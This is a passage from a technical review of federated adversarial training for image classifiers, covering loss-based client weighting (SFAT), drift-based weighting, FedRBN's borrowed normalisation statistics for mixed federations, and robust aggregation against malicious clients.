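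With 15 clients and mild skew (a Dirichlet parameter of 10), Lorica reached 60.83% natural accuracy and 57.52% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. Plain FAT reached 39.25% and 42.50%. These robust accuracies are hard to believe, because plain FAT scores higher under attack than on clean images, which can't happen in a sound evaluation. Lorica also scores higher under PGD than under single-step FGSM (54.26%), which suggests the PGD attack wasn't working properly. Qi and colleagues don't report accuracy under AutoAttack.

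The evidence for savings in communication is stronger. For a medium-sized transformer, adapters reduce the number of trainable parameters from 84.84 million to 1.04 million, and the measured upload time on one device fell from 15 seconds to 0.8. Adapters seem to suit large transformers better than small networks. In centralised tests, they raised robust accuracy from 59.02% to 62.10% on that transformer but lowered it from 54.36% to 46.73% on ResNet-18.

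### What clients have to reveal

The methods differ a lot in what they ask of the server and the other clients:

| Method | What clients send | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| FedDynAT's schedule alone | Weights | Nothing |
| FedCurvAT | Weights and one Fisher value per weight | Two extra sums from the server |
| CalFAT | Weights | Class counts, which stay on the client |
| DBFAT | Weights | Nothing |
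| EFAT | Weights and perturbed public images | A labelled public dataset |
| FedBAT | Weights and average features per class | Class averages from the server |
| Proximal term with input filter | Weights and the mask | Nothing |
| Lorica | Adapters only | A pre-trained model |

EFAT gives clients information about one another that plain FAT doesn't, because an image perturbed against a client's model shows where that model is weak. FedBAT's feature averages may also reveal private information, although Qiao and colleagues regard them as safe because they are averages. If a client has only one image of a class, the average describes that image, and a missing average can show that the client has no images of the class.

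CalFAT may even reveal less about clients' data than plain FAT. In the cat-and-dog example, ordinary training shifts each client's scores by log 9 towards its majority class, so a server that knows the task could estimate the client's class proportions from its model. The corrected models are identical across clients, so they don't reveal these proportions, though in real networks the correction would remove the shift less completely.

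## Should the server weight clients by their adversarial loss?

Giving slightly more weight to the clients with the lowest adversarial loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack by one to three points on skewed CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and by about half a point or less on CIFAR-100. Giving those clients less weight lowered robust accuracy. However, a client's loss can be high because its data are hard or unusual, and another line of work gives such clients more weight to protect them. Favouring low-loss clients improved average accuracy in the experiments, but the theory behind it doesn't explain the gains, and there is little evidence about the worst-served clients.

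### Favouring clients with low loss

Zhu and colleagues call their method slack federated adversarial training (SFAT). They argue that a client's attack amplifies the bias in its local model, and they treat a high adversarial loss as a rough sign of this bias. One round runs as follows:

1. Each client trains adversarially, as in plain FAT, and records its average loss on the adversarial examples.
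2. It sends the server its weights and this loss.
3. The server multiplies each loss by the client's share of the data, $N_k/N$, and sorts the results.
4. The server favours the $\hat K$ clients with the smallest results, where $\hat K$ is at most half of K, and averages the models:

$$\theta^{t+1}=\frac{\sum_k r_kN_k\theta_k^t}{\sum_k r_kN_k},\qquad r_k=\begin{cases}\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\alpha}&\text{for a favoured client}\\1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

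With five equal clients, one of them favoured, and α = 1/11, the ratio is 1.2. The favoured client gets a weight of 1.2/5.2, or about 0.231, and the others each get 1/5.2, or about 0.192. The main CIFAR-10 experiments with FedAvg used a ratio of 1.4, which gives weights of 0.259 and 0.185.

When clients hold different amounts of data, step 3 can rank a small client first even if its average loss is high. In one SVHN experiment, ten clients held between 50 and 16,700 images. Under the published formula, the smallest client would rank ahead of the largest unless its average loss were more than 334 times as high. Multiplying that client's weight by 1.2 barely changes the average, yet accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 72.09% to 73.85%. Zhu and colleagues also describe the losses as normalised by the amount of local data, so their code may have ranked clients by average loss instead.

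### What the slack objective proves

SFAT's objective is a lower bound on the robust loss. Write $a_k=(N_k/N)\rho_k(\theta)$ for client k's contribution to the robust loss, and number the clients so that these contributions increase. The slack objective is

$$\rho^\alpha(\theta)=(1+\alpha)\sum_{k\le\hat K}a_k+(1-\alpha)\sum_{k>\hat K}a_k$$

Subtracting it from the robust loss gives

$$\rho(\theta)-\rho^\alpha(\theta)=\alpha\Big(\sum_{k>\hat K}a_k-\sum_{k\le\hat K}a_k\Big)\;\ge\;0$$

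The difference can't be negative because the first sum has at least as many terms as the second, and each of them is at least as large.

Suppose five equal clients have losses of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, with a mean of 2. With one favoured client and α = 1/11, the slack objective is 1.855, but its weights add up to only 0.945. Rescaling them to add up to one, as in the server's average, gives 1.962. Multiplying an objective by a constant doesn't change which model minimises it, so about three quarters of the apparent reduction from 2 has no effect on training.

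Theorem 4.1 is correct that the slack objective falls as α grows, but wrong that it also falls as $\hat K$ grows. Favouring one more client raises the factor on that client's loss from 1 − α to 1 + α, so the objective goes up. In the example, it rises from 1.855 to 1.909 when the server favours two clients instead of one.

Theorem 4.2 applies the convergence result for centralised training described earlier to the slack objective. It assumes smoothness, limited gradient noise, and a loss that is λ-strongly concave in the input, meaning it curves downwards by at least λ in every direction. Ordinary classifiers don't satisfy the concavity assumption. Even for a linear classifier, cross-entropy is convex in the input, so it never curves downwards.

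Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient after T steps is at most

$$\Big(1+\alpha\frac{\xi}{N}\Big)\left(\frac{4L_{\theta x}^2a}{\lambda}+4\sigma\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta}{T}}\right)$$

The term containing a, the attack's shortfall, is the floor described earlier, which more training doesn't lower. The other symbols are:

- ξ is the number of examples on favoured clients minus the number on the others, averaged over training.
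- σ² limits the gradient noise.
- L limits how fast the gradient of the robust loss changes with the weights.
- Δ is the initial value of the slack objective minus its minimum.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that training converges faster when ξ is negative, which happens when one of five equal clients is favoured. The first factor of their bound is then 1 − 0.6/11 = 0.945, exactly the sum of the unnormalised weights. The bound is smaller because the objective has been scaled down, so rescaling the weights to add up to one removes the advantage. Their separate theorem for federated training doesn't settle whether this weighting speeds up convergence either, since they describe the effect of a large α on that bound as indefinite.

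### Results

The experimental case is stronger. Zhu and colleagues combined SFAT with FedAvg and with two algorithms designed for non-IID clients, FedProx and Scaffold. Each cell gives accuracy on skewed data without slack weighting and then with it:

| Accuracy (%) | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 58.13 → 63.36 | 32.56 → 37.14 | 29.17 → 31.66 |
| CIFAR-10, FedProx | 59.95 → 62.04 | 33.83 → 36.64 | 30.11 → 31.83 |
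| CIFAR-10, Scaffold | 61.44 → 63.16 | 34.08 → 37.33 | 31.03 → 33.32 |
| CIFAR-100, FedAvg | 34.63 → 35.65 | 15.40 → 16.24 | 12.23 → 12.45 |
| CIFAR-100, FedProx | 31.93 → 34.87 | 15.30 → 16.09 | 12.01 → 12.44 |
| CIFAR-100, Scaffold | 39.98 → 44.13 | 19.34 → 20.22 | 15.29 → 15.80 |
| SVHN, FedAvg | 91.52 → 91.26 | 68.98 → 72.04 | 66.59 → 68.89 |
| SVHN, FedProx | 91.00 → 91.19 | 68.48 → 71.84 | 65.76 → 68.84 |
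| SVHN, Scaffold | 90.82 → 90.93 | 69.51 → 71.77 | 67.19 → 68.37 |

Slack weighting raised robust accuracy in all nine comparisons. On CIFAR-10 with FedAvg, the gain was 4.6 points under PGD-20 but 2.5 under AutoAttack, so testing with PGD-20 alone makes the method look almost twice as effective. On CIFAR-100, slack weighting added only 0.2 points to FedAvg's AutoAttack accuracy, while switching from FedAvg to Scaffold without slack added 3.1.

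SFAT helped with more than one form of adversarial training. With TRADES, which balances natural accuracy against robustness, PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 31.64% to 35.10%. With MART, which emphasises misclassified examples, it rose from 36.27% to 38.90%. On CelebA, with 455 clients, it rose from 22.20% to 24.14%. SFAT also gave a gain of 2.7 points on SVHN when only four of the 20 clients took part in each round.

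SFAT has an extra parameter to tune, α, which may slightly favour it in these comparisons. Zhu and colleagues suggest raising α until performance drops, and they used different values for different datasets and algorithms. If they judged performance on the test set, the reported gains would be somewhat too high.

### Two controls

In the first control, the same weighting lowered natural accuracy under ordinary training, which suggests that the benefit is specific to adversarial training. Zhu and colleagues explain that ordinary training has no inner maximisation to relax, so the slack only biases the objective. Robust overfitting could also explain the difference, since it is also specific to adversarial training.

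The second control reversed the rule by giving the client with the lowest loss less weight than the others:

| Ratio | Weight of lowest-loss client | CIFAR-10, natural (%) | CIFAR-10, PGD-20 (%) | SVHN, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.130 | 40.47 | 24.36 | 58.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.167 | 50.45 | 27.86 | 64.35 |
| 1.0 (plain FAT) | 0.200 | 57.45 | 32.58 | 68.87 |
| 1.2 | 0.231 | 62.26 | 35.83 | 71.72 |
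| 1.4 | 0.259 | 63.44 | 37.17 | 73.12 |

(The paper prints 36.17% in one table and 37.17% in others for CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 at a ratio of 1.4.)

Robust accuracy rises with the ratio at every step on both datasets. This is the best evidence that the ranking by loss carries useful information, because a rule that merely added variety to the average should help whether the ratio was raised or lowered. The effect is surprisingly large, though. Lowering one client's weight from 0.200 to 0.167 reduced natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 by seven points.

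It is less clear what the ranking by loss reflects. On CIFAR-10, SFAT helped IID clients at least as much as skewed ones under PGD-20. On SVHN with FedAvg, it gained 2.13 points for IID clients and 2.85 for skewed ones. Differences in loss between IID clients should be mostly chance, so favouring the client with the lowest loss shouldn't do much to correct biased data. Repeating the reversal on IID clients, and adding a run that favours a random client in each round, would help show what the ranking reflects.

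### The case for clients with high loss

Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, question whether the average over all training data is the right target. They imagine a service trained mostly on data from expensive phones, 70% of whose owners are technical users. If most people own other phones, and only 5% of those owners are technical users, the model suits the training data but not the wider public. Their alternative is to minimise the loss under the worst mixture of clients:

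$$\min_\theta\max_{\lambda\in\Lambda}\sum_{k=1}^K\lambda_k\,\ell_k(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_k$ is client k's loss and Λ is the set of mixtures the server is meant to guard against. If Λ contains every mixture, the worst one puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, as in the distributionally robust federated averaging described earlier.

Mohri and colleagues give an example in which unlimited data don't help. Two equal clients have the same input x. Client 1's label is always 1, while client 2's label is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There is no attack, and the model only has to choose a probability for label 1. Adding SFAT's weights to their example gives:

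| Weighting | Probability of label 1 | Client 1's loss | Client 2's loss | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.750 | 0.288 | 0.837 | 0.562 |
| Worst client | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Low loss favoured, ratio 1.2 | 0.773 | 0.258 | 0.870 | 0.564 |

Protecting client 2 lowers its loss by 0.144 but raises client 1's by 0.405. Favouring client 1 widens the gap between their losses. Client 2's loss can never fall below 0.693, because its labels are as random as fair coin tosses. A high loss therefore doesn't show that a client is badly served, nor does it show that the client's update is biased.

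Later methods soften the worst-case rule. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* describes q-FFL as weighting clients by their loss raised to a power q, so a larger q moves it closer to the worst case. *GIFAIR-FL* (2021) weights clients by the rank of their losses, on the grounds that agnostic federated learning can be too pessimistic for everyone except the worst client. It also suggests that holding back low-loss clients may prevent overfitting, which matters for FAT because a low training loss may come from memorising adversarial examples. *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) notes that the generalisation guarantee for the worst-case objective depends on the smallest client's dataset and is loose when clients have only a few hundred examples.

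Zhu and colleagues treat their reversed rule as similar in spirit to agnostic federated learning and conclude that agnostic federated learning doesn't suit FAT. But the reversed rule only partly tests this, because it lowers one client's weight by a fixed ratio and weights the other four equally, whereas agnostic federated learning can concentrate weight on the worst client. They also judged the rule by average accuracy, which isn't what agnostic federated learning is designed to maximise.

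### When a low loss points to the wrong client

The earlier example with one weight and two clients shows how SFAT can reduce the error from averaging. With ε = 0.5, the clients train to 2 and 0.5, where their adversarial losses are 0.5 and 0.031. Plain averaging gives 1.25, with a robust loss of 1.602. SFAT favours client 2, and a ratio of 1.2 moves the average to 1.18, closer to the global minimiser at 0.538, and lowers the robust loss to 1.451.

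Client 2 has the steeper curve and so should get more weight, and SFAT helps here because client 2 also has the lower loss. Suppose client 2's loss were higher by 1 for every model, perhaps because its data contained errors that no model could predict. Its gradient and the best weights would stay the same, but the server would now give more weight to client 1. The average would move to 1.32, and the robust loss, excluding the added constant, would rise to 1.767.

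One remedy is to measure the gap between each client's loss and the lowest loss it could reach. Zhu and colleagues tested a rule of this kind, FedSoftBetter, on CIFAR-10. It reached 32.78% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 32.58% for plain FAT and 37.17% for SFAT. This is evidence against the idea that SFAT works by identifying clients that are far from their own optimum, but FedSoftBetter also differs from SFAT in how it turns these gaps into weights.

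### Does the rule neglect some clients?

If the same clients always had the lowest loss, SFAT would favour them throughout training and move the model away from the others. Zhu and colleagues reply that the favoured client kept changing in a CIFAR-10 run with five clients, and that each client was favoured about equally often. Over the whole run, each client's average weight would then be close to the 0.2 that FedAvg gives it. This addresses the concern for that run, but it doesn't guarantee that SFAT would sometimes favour a client with rare data in a larger federation.

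They also measured robust accuracy client by client. On CIFAR-10 they used the clients' training data. On SVHN they also held out part of each client's data:

| Robust accuracy by client (%) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training data, plain FAT | 59.35 | 65.97 | 75.96 | 77.12 | 80.37 |
| CIFAR-10, training data, SFAT | 60.05 | 66.57 | 77.17 | 78.79 | 83.23 |
| SVHN, held-out data, plain FAT | 72.96 | 70.64 | 64.30 | 61.97 | 66.57 |
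| SVHN, held-out data, SFAT | 73.65 | 71.46 | 65.80 | 63.48 | 66.62 |

Every client gained with SFAT. On SVHN the worst client gained 1.5 points, and the gap between best and worst narrowed from 11.0 to 10.2 points. On CIFAR-10 the best client gained 2.9 points and the worst only 0.7, which widened the gap from 21.0 to 23.2. *FedAA* (2024) calls a model fairer when its performance varies less between clients, and by that definition SFAT made the SVHN model slightly fairer. The CIFAR-10 figures are much weaker evidence about fairness, because they come from training images and far exceed the model's robust accuracy on new ones.

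The CIFAR-10 accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the clients taking equal turns at having the lowest loss. Client 5 is more than 20 points ahead of client 1, so one would expect it to have the lowest loss in most rounds. But the ranking uses losses recorded during local training, which may not follow the accuracies in the table.

### Recent rules based on loss

Papers from 2025 and 2026 use high loss both as a reason to raise a client's weight and as a reason to lower it. *DFedReweighting* (2025), which covers federations without a central server, uses a loss-based softmax that gives high-loss clients more weight to even out accuracy between clients. When the goal is to resist malicious clients, it gives almost no weight to updates with unusually high loss. The right choice therefore depends on whether a high loss more likely comes from an underserved client or a malicious one.

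*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tests a rule that favours clients with low training loss, scoring them by its inverse, but gives every client a weight of at least 0.05 so that none is ignored. FedASL, a baseline in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning* (2026), favours clients whose loss is close to the median. Unlike SFAT, it would give less weight to a client with an unusually low loss, which might help if that client had overfitted. Both rules were designed for other settings, so their results don't show how they would work with adversarially trained clients. *Slack Federated Adversarial Training* (Zhu, Han and colleagues, 2025) stays closer to FAT and extends SFAT to federations where some clients use standard training.

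### Weighting by drift in the last layer

The server can also look for biased updates in the weights themselves. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2026), in *Federated Adversarial Training with Transformers*, use only the classification head, the last layer, which turns the network's features into class scores. They chose this layer because label skew affects it strongly. Their method, FedWAvg, compares the head g of the model that the server sent out with the head $l_k$ that client k returns:

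$$c_k=\frac{g\cdot l_k}{\|g\|\,\|l_k\|},\qquad w_k=\frac{\exp(q\,c_k)}{\sum_j\exp(q\,c_j)}$$

The cosine $c_k$ is 1 if the head still points in the same direction and falls as it turns away. The scale q sets how strongly the weights depend on the cosine. If one of five clients has a cosine of 0.99 and the other four have 0.95, the first gets a weight of 0.206 with q = 1 and 0.272 with q = 10. The second weight is close to the one SFAT gives a favoured client at a ratio of 1.4. FedWAvg needs no extra communication, because the server already receives every head.

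Aldahdooh and colleagues prove that the weighted average of the clients' head drift, $2(1-c_k)$, is never higher than the plain average. This is because clients with less drift get more weight, and it doesn't mean that any client drifts less. They say that the theorem doesn't show an improvement in robust accuracy, and they don't claim that the method converges. A standard convergence proof would need fixed weights, but these weights depend on the models and change every round.

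They trained 12 variants of vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with five clients, 50 rounds and one local epoch per round. All the models started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, and clients perturbed half of each batch with seven-step PGD. Averaged over the 12 variants, robust accuracy was:

| Robust accuracy (%), mean of 12 variants | FedAvg | FedWAvg, q = 1 | FedWAvg, q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
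| Four classes per client | 22.8 | 23.2 | 23.3 |
| Two classes per client | 8.0 | 9.0 | 11.3 |

With four classes per client, FedWAvg beat FedAvg on six variants with q = 1 and on only three with q = 10, so the small average gain was not consistent across variants. With two classes per client, FedWAvg with q = 10 beat FedAvg on ten of the 12, though mean natural accuracy fell from 71.2% to 69.6%. Those robust accuracies are too low to be of much use. A model that gave every image the same label would score 10% under any attack, and the best variant reached only 14.09%. Aldahdooh and colleagues didn't test against AutoAttack, which would probably lower these figures further.

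FedWAvg acts mainly in the first ten rounds or so, after which the cosines are nearly equal and the method is almost the same as FedAvg. SFAT keeps its ratio throughout training and is meant to prevent the loss of robustness in later rounds. When Zhu and colleagues gradually reduced the ratio from 1.4 to 1 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 37.17% to 36.23%, and natural accuracy from 63.44% to 60.63%. FedWAvg may therefore miss much of what SFAT gains, although the two methods were tested on very different networks.

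Weighting clients by drift has the same problem with rare data. Fitting unusual classes can require a client to rotate its classification head further than other clients do, and FedWAvg then gives that client less weight. Aldahdooh and colleagues report accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set, which can't show whether the global model performs worse for such clients.

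## Does robustness spread when only some clients train adversarially?

Robustness spreads to some extent, but how far depends heavily on the data. In one experiment on digit images where a fifth of the clients trained adversarially, plain averaging reached 42.6% robust accuracy, compared with 58.3% when every client trained adversarially. FedRBN, a method that also passes on normalisation statistics, reached 55.8%. But when other researchers tested FedRBN on larger photographs, its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero.

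Adversarial training with a seven-step attack multiplies a client's computation by about eight. A real federation may therefore mix clients that have enough compute for it ("robust clients" below) with clients that train only on clean images ("ordinary clients").

### Averaging a robust model with an ordinary one

If every client takes one gradient step per round and robust clients hold a share p of the data, the server's average is

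$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t-\eta\big[p\,\nabla\rho_S(\theta^t)+(1-p)\,\nabla\ell_T(\theta^t)\big]$$

where $\rho_S$ is the robust loss on the robust clients' data and $\ell_T$ is the ordinary loss on everyone else's. Nothing in this objective penalises a successful attack on an ordinary client's images. Any robustness there has to carry over from other clients' data, which is harder when the data differ.

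Averaging loses some of the robustness even when all clients have identical data. In the one-weight model again, suppose every client has the single example x = 1, y = 2. With ε = 1.5, the attacker can reverse the sign of the input, so the robust loss is lowest at w = 0, where it is 2. Ordinary clients train to w = 2, where the robust loss is 4.5. If one client in five trains adversarially and all of them train to convergence, the average weight is 1.6, with a robust loss of 3.92. This is only 23% of the possible reduction from 4.5 to 2.

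Neural networks could do better or worse than this. The barriers described earlier between robust and ordinary networks suggest they would do worse, but federated clients start each round from the same weights, which should help. Shah and colleagues averaged two robust models, so their test doesn't cover averaging a robust model with an ordinary one. Nobody seems to have measured the robust loss at points between a robust client's model and an ordinary client's model after one round.

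If every client contributes, perturbing a small share of the images can give much of the robustness of perturbing them all. Chen and colleagues varied the share of data that clients perturbed when training CalFAT on SVHN. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 1.25% with no perturbed images, 32.35% with 30% and 41.64% with all of them. It might therefore be better for every client to perturb a few images than for a few clients to perturb all of theirs, though this experiment didn't compare the two.

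### Why normalisation gets in the way

Hong, Wang and colleagues, in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, a paper from the AAAI conference of 2023, trace much of the problem to batch normalisation. The layer rescales each activation a as

$$\mathrm{BN}(a)=s\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+c}}+b$$

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activations, and s and b are a scale and shift learned during training. The small constant c prevents division by zero. During training, the layer usually computes μ and σ² from the current batch and keeps a running average of them for use at test time.

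Clean and perturbed images need different values of μ and σ². Xie and Yuille (2019) found in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* that perturbed images produced larger running means and variances, even though both kinds passed through the same filters. This is probably because the attack follows the network's gradients, so pixel changes too small to see can add up inside the network.

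Suppose activations have mean 0 and variance 1 on clean images, and mean 0.5 and variance 4 on perturbed ones. Before any learned scaling, an activation of 1 normalises to 1.0 with the clean statistics and 0.25 with the perturbed ones. Pooling the two equally gives 0.47, which matches neither. Dual batch normalisation avoids this by keeping separate statistics for clean and perturbed images.

Clients' statistics also differ because their images differ, so the FedBN method leaves each client's normalisation layers out of the average. Combining the two ideas works well if every client trains adversarially, but an ordinary client never generates perturbed images, so it has no adversarial statistics.

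### How FedRBN passes robustness on

FedRBN fills the gap with statistics from the robust clients. In each round:

1. Robust clients train on clean and perturbed images, recording separate statistics for each.
2. The server averages the other weights across all clients.
3. For each ordinary client, the server estimates adversarial statistics as a weighted average of the robust clients' statistics. Robust clients whose clean statistics resemble the ordinary client's get more weight.
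4. The ordinary client freezes these borrowed statistics and trains on its clean images, using the loss

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x;\mathrm{BN}_{\text{clean}}),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x;\mathrm{BN}_{\text{adv}}),y\big)$$

The second term makes the shared weights work with the adversarial statistics, which the model uses at test time. Computing it takes a second pass through the network but no attack. Each client gets its own model, with shared weights but separate normalisation statistics.

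The weights in step 3 are very sensitive to similarity. They come from a softmax with temperature 0.01, so if two robust clients have similarities of 0.99 and 0.95, the first gets 98% of the weight. The published formula also divides by the number of robust clients, although the weights already add up to one. Applying it literally would make the borrowed variances far too small. Compared with equal weights, this weighting changed robust accuracy by less than two points in seven of eight comparisons and raised it by seven points in the other.

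### What Hong and colleagues found

The FedRBN experiments used Digits, which combines five sources of digit images, and DomainNet, which has larger images in six styles, such as photographs and sketches. Digits had 50 clients and DomainNet had 30. Each client held images from one source, so clients differed in how their images looked rather than in their class proportions. Clients that trained adversarially weighted clean and adversarial loss equally and used seven-step PGD with ε = 8.

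In the table, "20%" means that a fifth of the clients from each source were robust. "One source" means that only clients with MNIST digits, or only clients with DomainNet photographs, were robust.

| Robust accuracy (%) | Digits: all / 20% / one source | DomainNet: all / 20% / one source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.3 / 42.6 / 38.4 | 24.6 / 15.4 / 10.7 |
| Local normalisation | 60.0 / 41.2 / 36.5 | 35.2 / 20.3 / 15.7 |
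| Dual normalisation | 60.0 / 48.8 / 40.2 | 27.6 / 16.6 / 13.0 |
| FedRBN, λ = 0 | 62.0 / 51.0 / 41.5 | 35.7 / 21.4 / 12.8 |
| FedRBN, λ = 0.5 | 62.0 / 55.8 / 58.5 | 35.7 / 28.1 / 26.4 |

With λ = 0.5 and 20% robust clients, FedRBN came within 6.2 points of its fully robust result on Digits while using about 40% of the computation. FedRBN also kept its advantage under AutoAttack. In a separate test on Digits, FedRBN reached 48.3% robust accuracy and plain averaging reached 32.9%, while their natural accuracy was almost the same.

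Borrowed statistics account for only part of the gain. On Digits with 20% robust clients and λ = 0, testing with borrowed adversarial statistics instead of the client's own clean ones raised robust accuracy from 41.9% to 51.0%. On DomainNet, the same change lowered robust accuracy from 22.1% to 21.4%, and most of the overall gain there came from the extra loss term.

With λ = 0.5, FedRBN did better on Digits when all the robust clients held MNIST images (58.5%) than when the same number were spread over all five sources (55.8%). This is hard to explain, because if robustness carries over poorly between different kinds of image, spreading out the robust clients should give the better result, as it does with λ = 0.

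Long local training is especially harmful to a mixed federation when clients do not borrow normalisation statistics. The 2021 preprint of *Federated Robustness Propagation* reports a test on Digits in which 20% of the clients from three of the five sources were robust. Increasing local epochs from one to eight lowered robust accuracy from 50.9% to 30.9% with local normalisation alone, but only from 60.0% to 53.4% with FedRBN, which borrows statistics. Natural accuracy also dropped sharply with both methods, so part of the loss is ordinary client drift. But the ratio of robust to natural accuracy fell from 61% to 49% with local normalisation alone, while it rose from 72% to 78% with FedRBN.

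The borrowed statistics can also destabilise training. On DomainNet, λ = 0.5 produced exploding gradients until Hong and colleagues capped their size.

### Weaker results in later comparisons

FedRBN did much worse when Tang and colleagues tested it with 100 clients that had different amounts of memory. Clients with too little memory for adversarial training used clean images instead. The listed devices suggest that roughly a third of the clients had enough memory in the setting shown here.

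| Accuracy (%) | Natural | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all clients robust | 79.74 | 56.76 | 55.01 |
| CIFAR-10, FedRBN | 84.81 | 42.88 | 39.82 |
| Caltech-256, all clients robust | 46.56 | 19.76 | 18.36 |
| Caltech-256, FedRBN | 78.38 | 3.14 | 0 |

On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, FedRBN's model behaved almost like an ordinarily trained one, accurate on clean images but not robust to attack. On CIFAR-10, clients did better when they trained adversarially on whatever part of the network fitted in memory. One such method, FedRolex, reached 53.51% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 67.14% on clean images.

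*FADE* (2022) similarly reports that neither FedRBN nor a partly adversarial version of FedDynAT maintained robustness when 20% of clients could train the full model adversarially. At 40%, the baseline methods were still much less robust than a fully adversarial federation. FADE, which has weaker clients adversarially train a small module of the network, nearly matched the fully adversarial federation in most experiments at 40%.

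In Chen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 with label skew, FedRBN reached 21.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point below plain FAT. This test is less relevant because FedRBN targets differences in how images look, not in how labels are distributed. They also don't state what share of the clients trained adversarially, and if all of them did, there were no other clients for robustness to spread to.

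### Averaging the two groups separately

The server could also change how much weight robust clients get. The original slack weighting favours clients with low loss. In a mixed federation, ordinary clients measure their loss on clean images, where it is usually lower than on adversarial ones, so ranking all clients together would tend to favour the least robust models.

SFAT*, the extension to mixed federations by Zhu and colleagues, uses hierarchical aggregation, in which the server first combines updates from clients of the same kind and then combines the two groups' results. This avoids comparing clean losses with adversarial ones and lets the server set the robust group's influence independently of its size. If 20 of 100 equal clients are robust and the server gives each group half the weight, each robust client counts four times as much as an ordinary one.

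In the one-weight example, this would move the average from 1.6 to 1 and lower the robust loss from 3.92 to 3.13, but raise the ordinary loss from 0.08 to 0.5. In a real federation, if the robust clients held unusual data, the model would also fit the other clients' data less well.

### A single attack step for every client

If every client can run one attack step, the clients don't need to be divided into two groups. *SAFE*, from January 2026, has every client train adversarially for brain-computer interfaces, which translate electrical signals from the scalp into commands. Each client holds one person's recordings and perturbs them with single-step FGSM. It also perturbs the model's weights before each update, to make the model less sensitive to small changes in them. Together these take about three forward and three backward passes per update, compared with eight of each for seven-step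 PGD.

Clients keep their normalisation layers local during training. For testing, the server averages the learned scales and shifts, but the model computes means and variances from each test batch. The study used five datasets with 8 to 14 people each, and always tested on a person left out of training.

On a dataset with six types of imagined movement, where guessing would score 16.7%, the accuracies averaged over classes were:

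| Accuracy (%) | Clean | White-box attacks | Black-box attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 35.5 | 10.3 | 26.2 |
| FGSM training only | 26.1 | 20.3 | 25.5 |
| Local normalisation only | 42.3 | 12.9 | 40.9 |
| Both | 40.7 | 25.0 | 40.1 |
| Both, plus weight perturbation | 41.9 | 27.8 | 41.3 |

FGSM training provided most of the robustness to white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's weights, but without local normalisation it lowered clean accuracy by nine points. Local normalisation alone accounted for almost all of the improvement under black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. On a two-class dataset of responses to stimuli, the full method scored 81.6% on clean signals and 75.1% under white-box attacks.

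A model trained against a single-step attack may learn to defeat that attack without becoming robust. FGSM uses the gradient at the clean input to take one step of size ε. The network can learn a loss that rises up to half that distance and then falls again, so the loss is low at the training example but higher at points in between, which an attack with smaller steps can find. Mądry and colleagues reported this failure at larger radii. Wong, Rice and Kolter showed in 2020 that starting the single step from a random point helps a lot, but training can still collapse suddenly. SAFE's published formula has no random start.

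SAFE's tests include PGD and AutoAttack as well as FGSM, but the white-box scores in the table combine all three attacks, so a high score under FGSM could hide a low one under the others. The test-time normalisation also makes the scores harder to interpret, because each prediction depends on the other seven signals in its batch, while attacks such as AutoAttack normally assume that a model handles each input separately.

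### What remains unmeasured about averaging normalisation layers

As published, FedRBN copies means and variances but treats scales and shifts as ordinary shared weights, so it may be passing on the less important part of the batch-normalisation layer. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, found that separate scales and shifts matter more than separate statistics, and that the gap between clean and perturbed images is not very large. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* found that separate scales and shifts were enough, even with shared statistics. Both results concern centralised training, and Hong and colleagues' comparisons don't include copying adversarial scales and shifts instead.

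Averaging the statistics also introduces an error. If two equal clients have activations with means of 0 and 2 and a variance of 1 each, their pooled data has a variance of 2, but averaging their variances gives 1 because it ignores the difference between their means. None of these experiments measures how much of plain FAT's lost robustness comes from this error. To measure this, one could recompute a finished global model's statistics on pooled clean or perturbed images, leave its weights unchanged, and test it again.

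Other normalisation layers would avoid the error. Layer normalisation, which most vision transformers use, rescales each input by its own statistics and keeps no running averages. FedRBN would have no statistics to copy in such a network, but robust clients could still share separate scales and shifts for perturbed inputs.

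## Can robust updates be averaged safely when some clients are malicious?

Averaging robust updates is only partly safe when some clients are malicious. A server can stop a few malicious clients from controlling the average by ignoring updates that differ from the rest, but honest clients with unusual data also send such updates. In experiments with similar clients and no malicious ones, this protection usually reduced the robustness of adversarially trained models only slightly. Robustness fell much more when malicious clients took part or when only some clients trained adversarially.

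### Rules that replace the average

Suppose five clients each send a value for the same weight. Four honest clients send 1, 2, 3 and 5, which average 2.75, and a malicious client sends 100. The plain average is 22.2, and the malicious client could move it anywhere by sending a different number. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the usual remedy, which is to use a robust aggregation rule instead of the average. Let f be the number of malicious clients that the server wants to tolerate, here one. Common rules include:

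- The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight, here 3.
- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each weight and averages the rest. Here it averages 2, 3 and 5, which gives 3.33.
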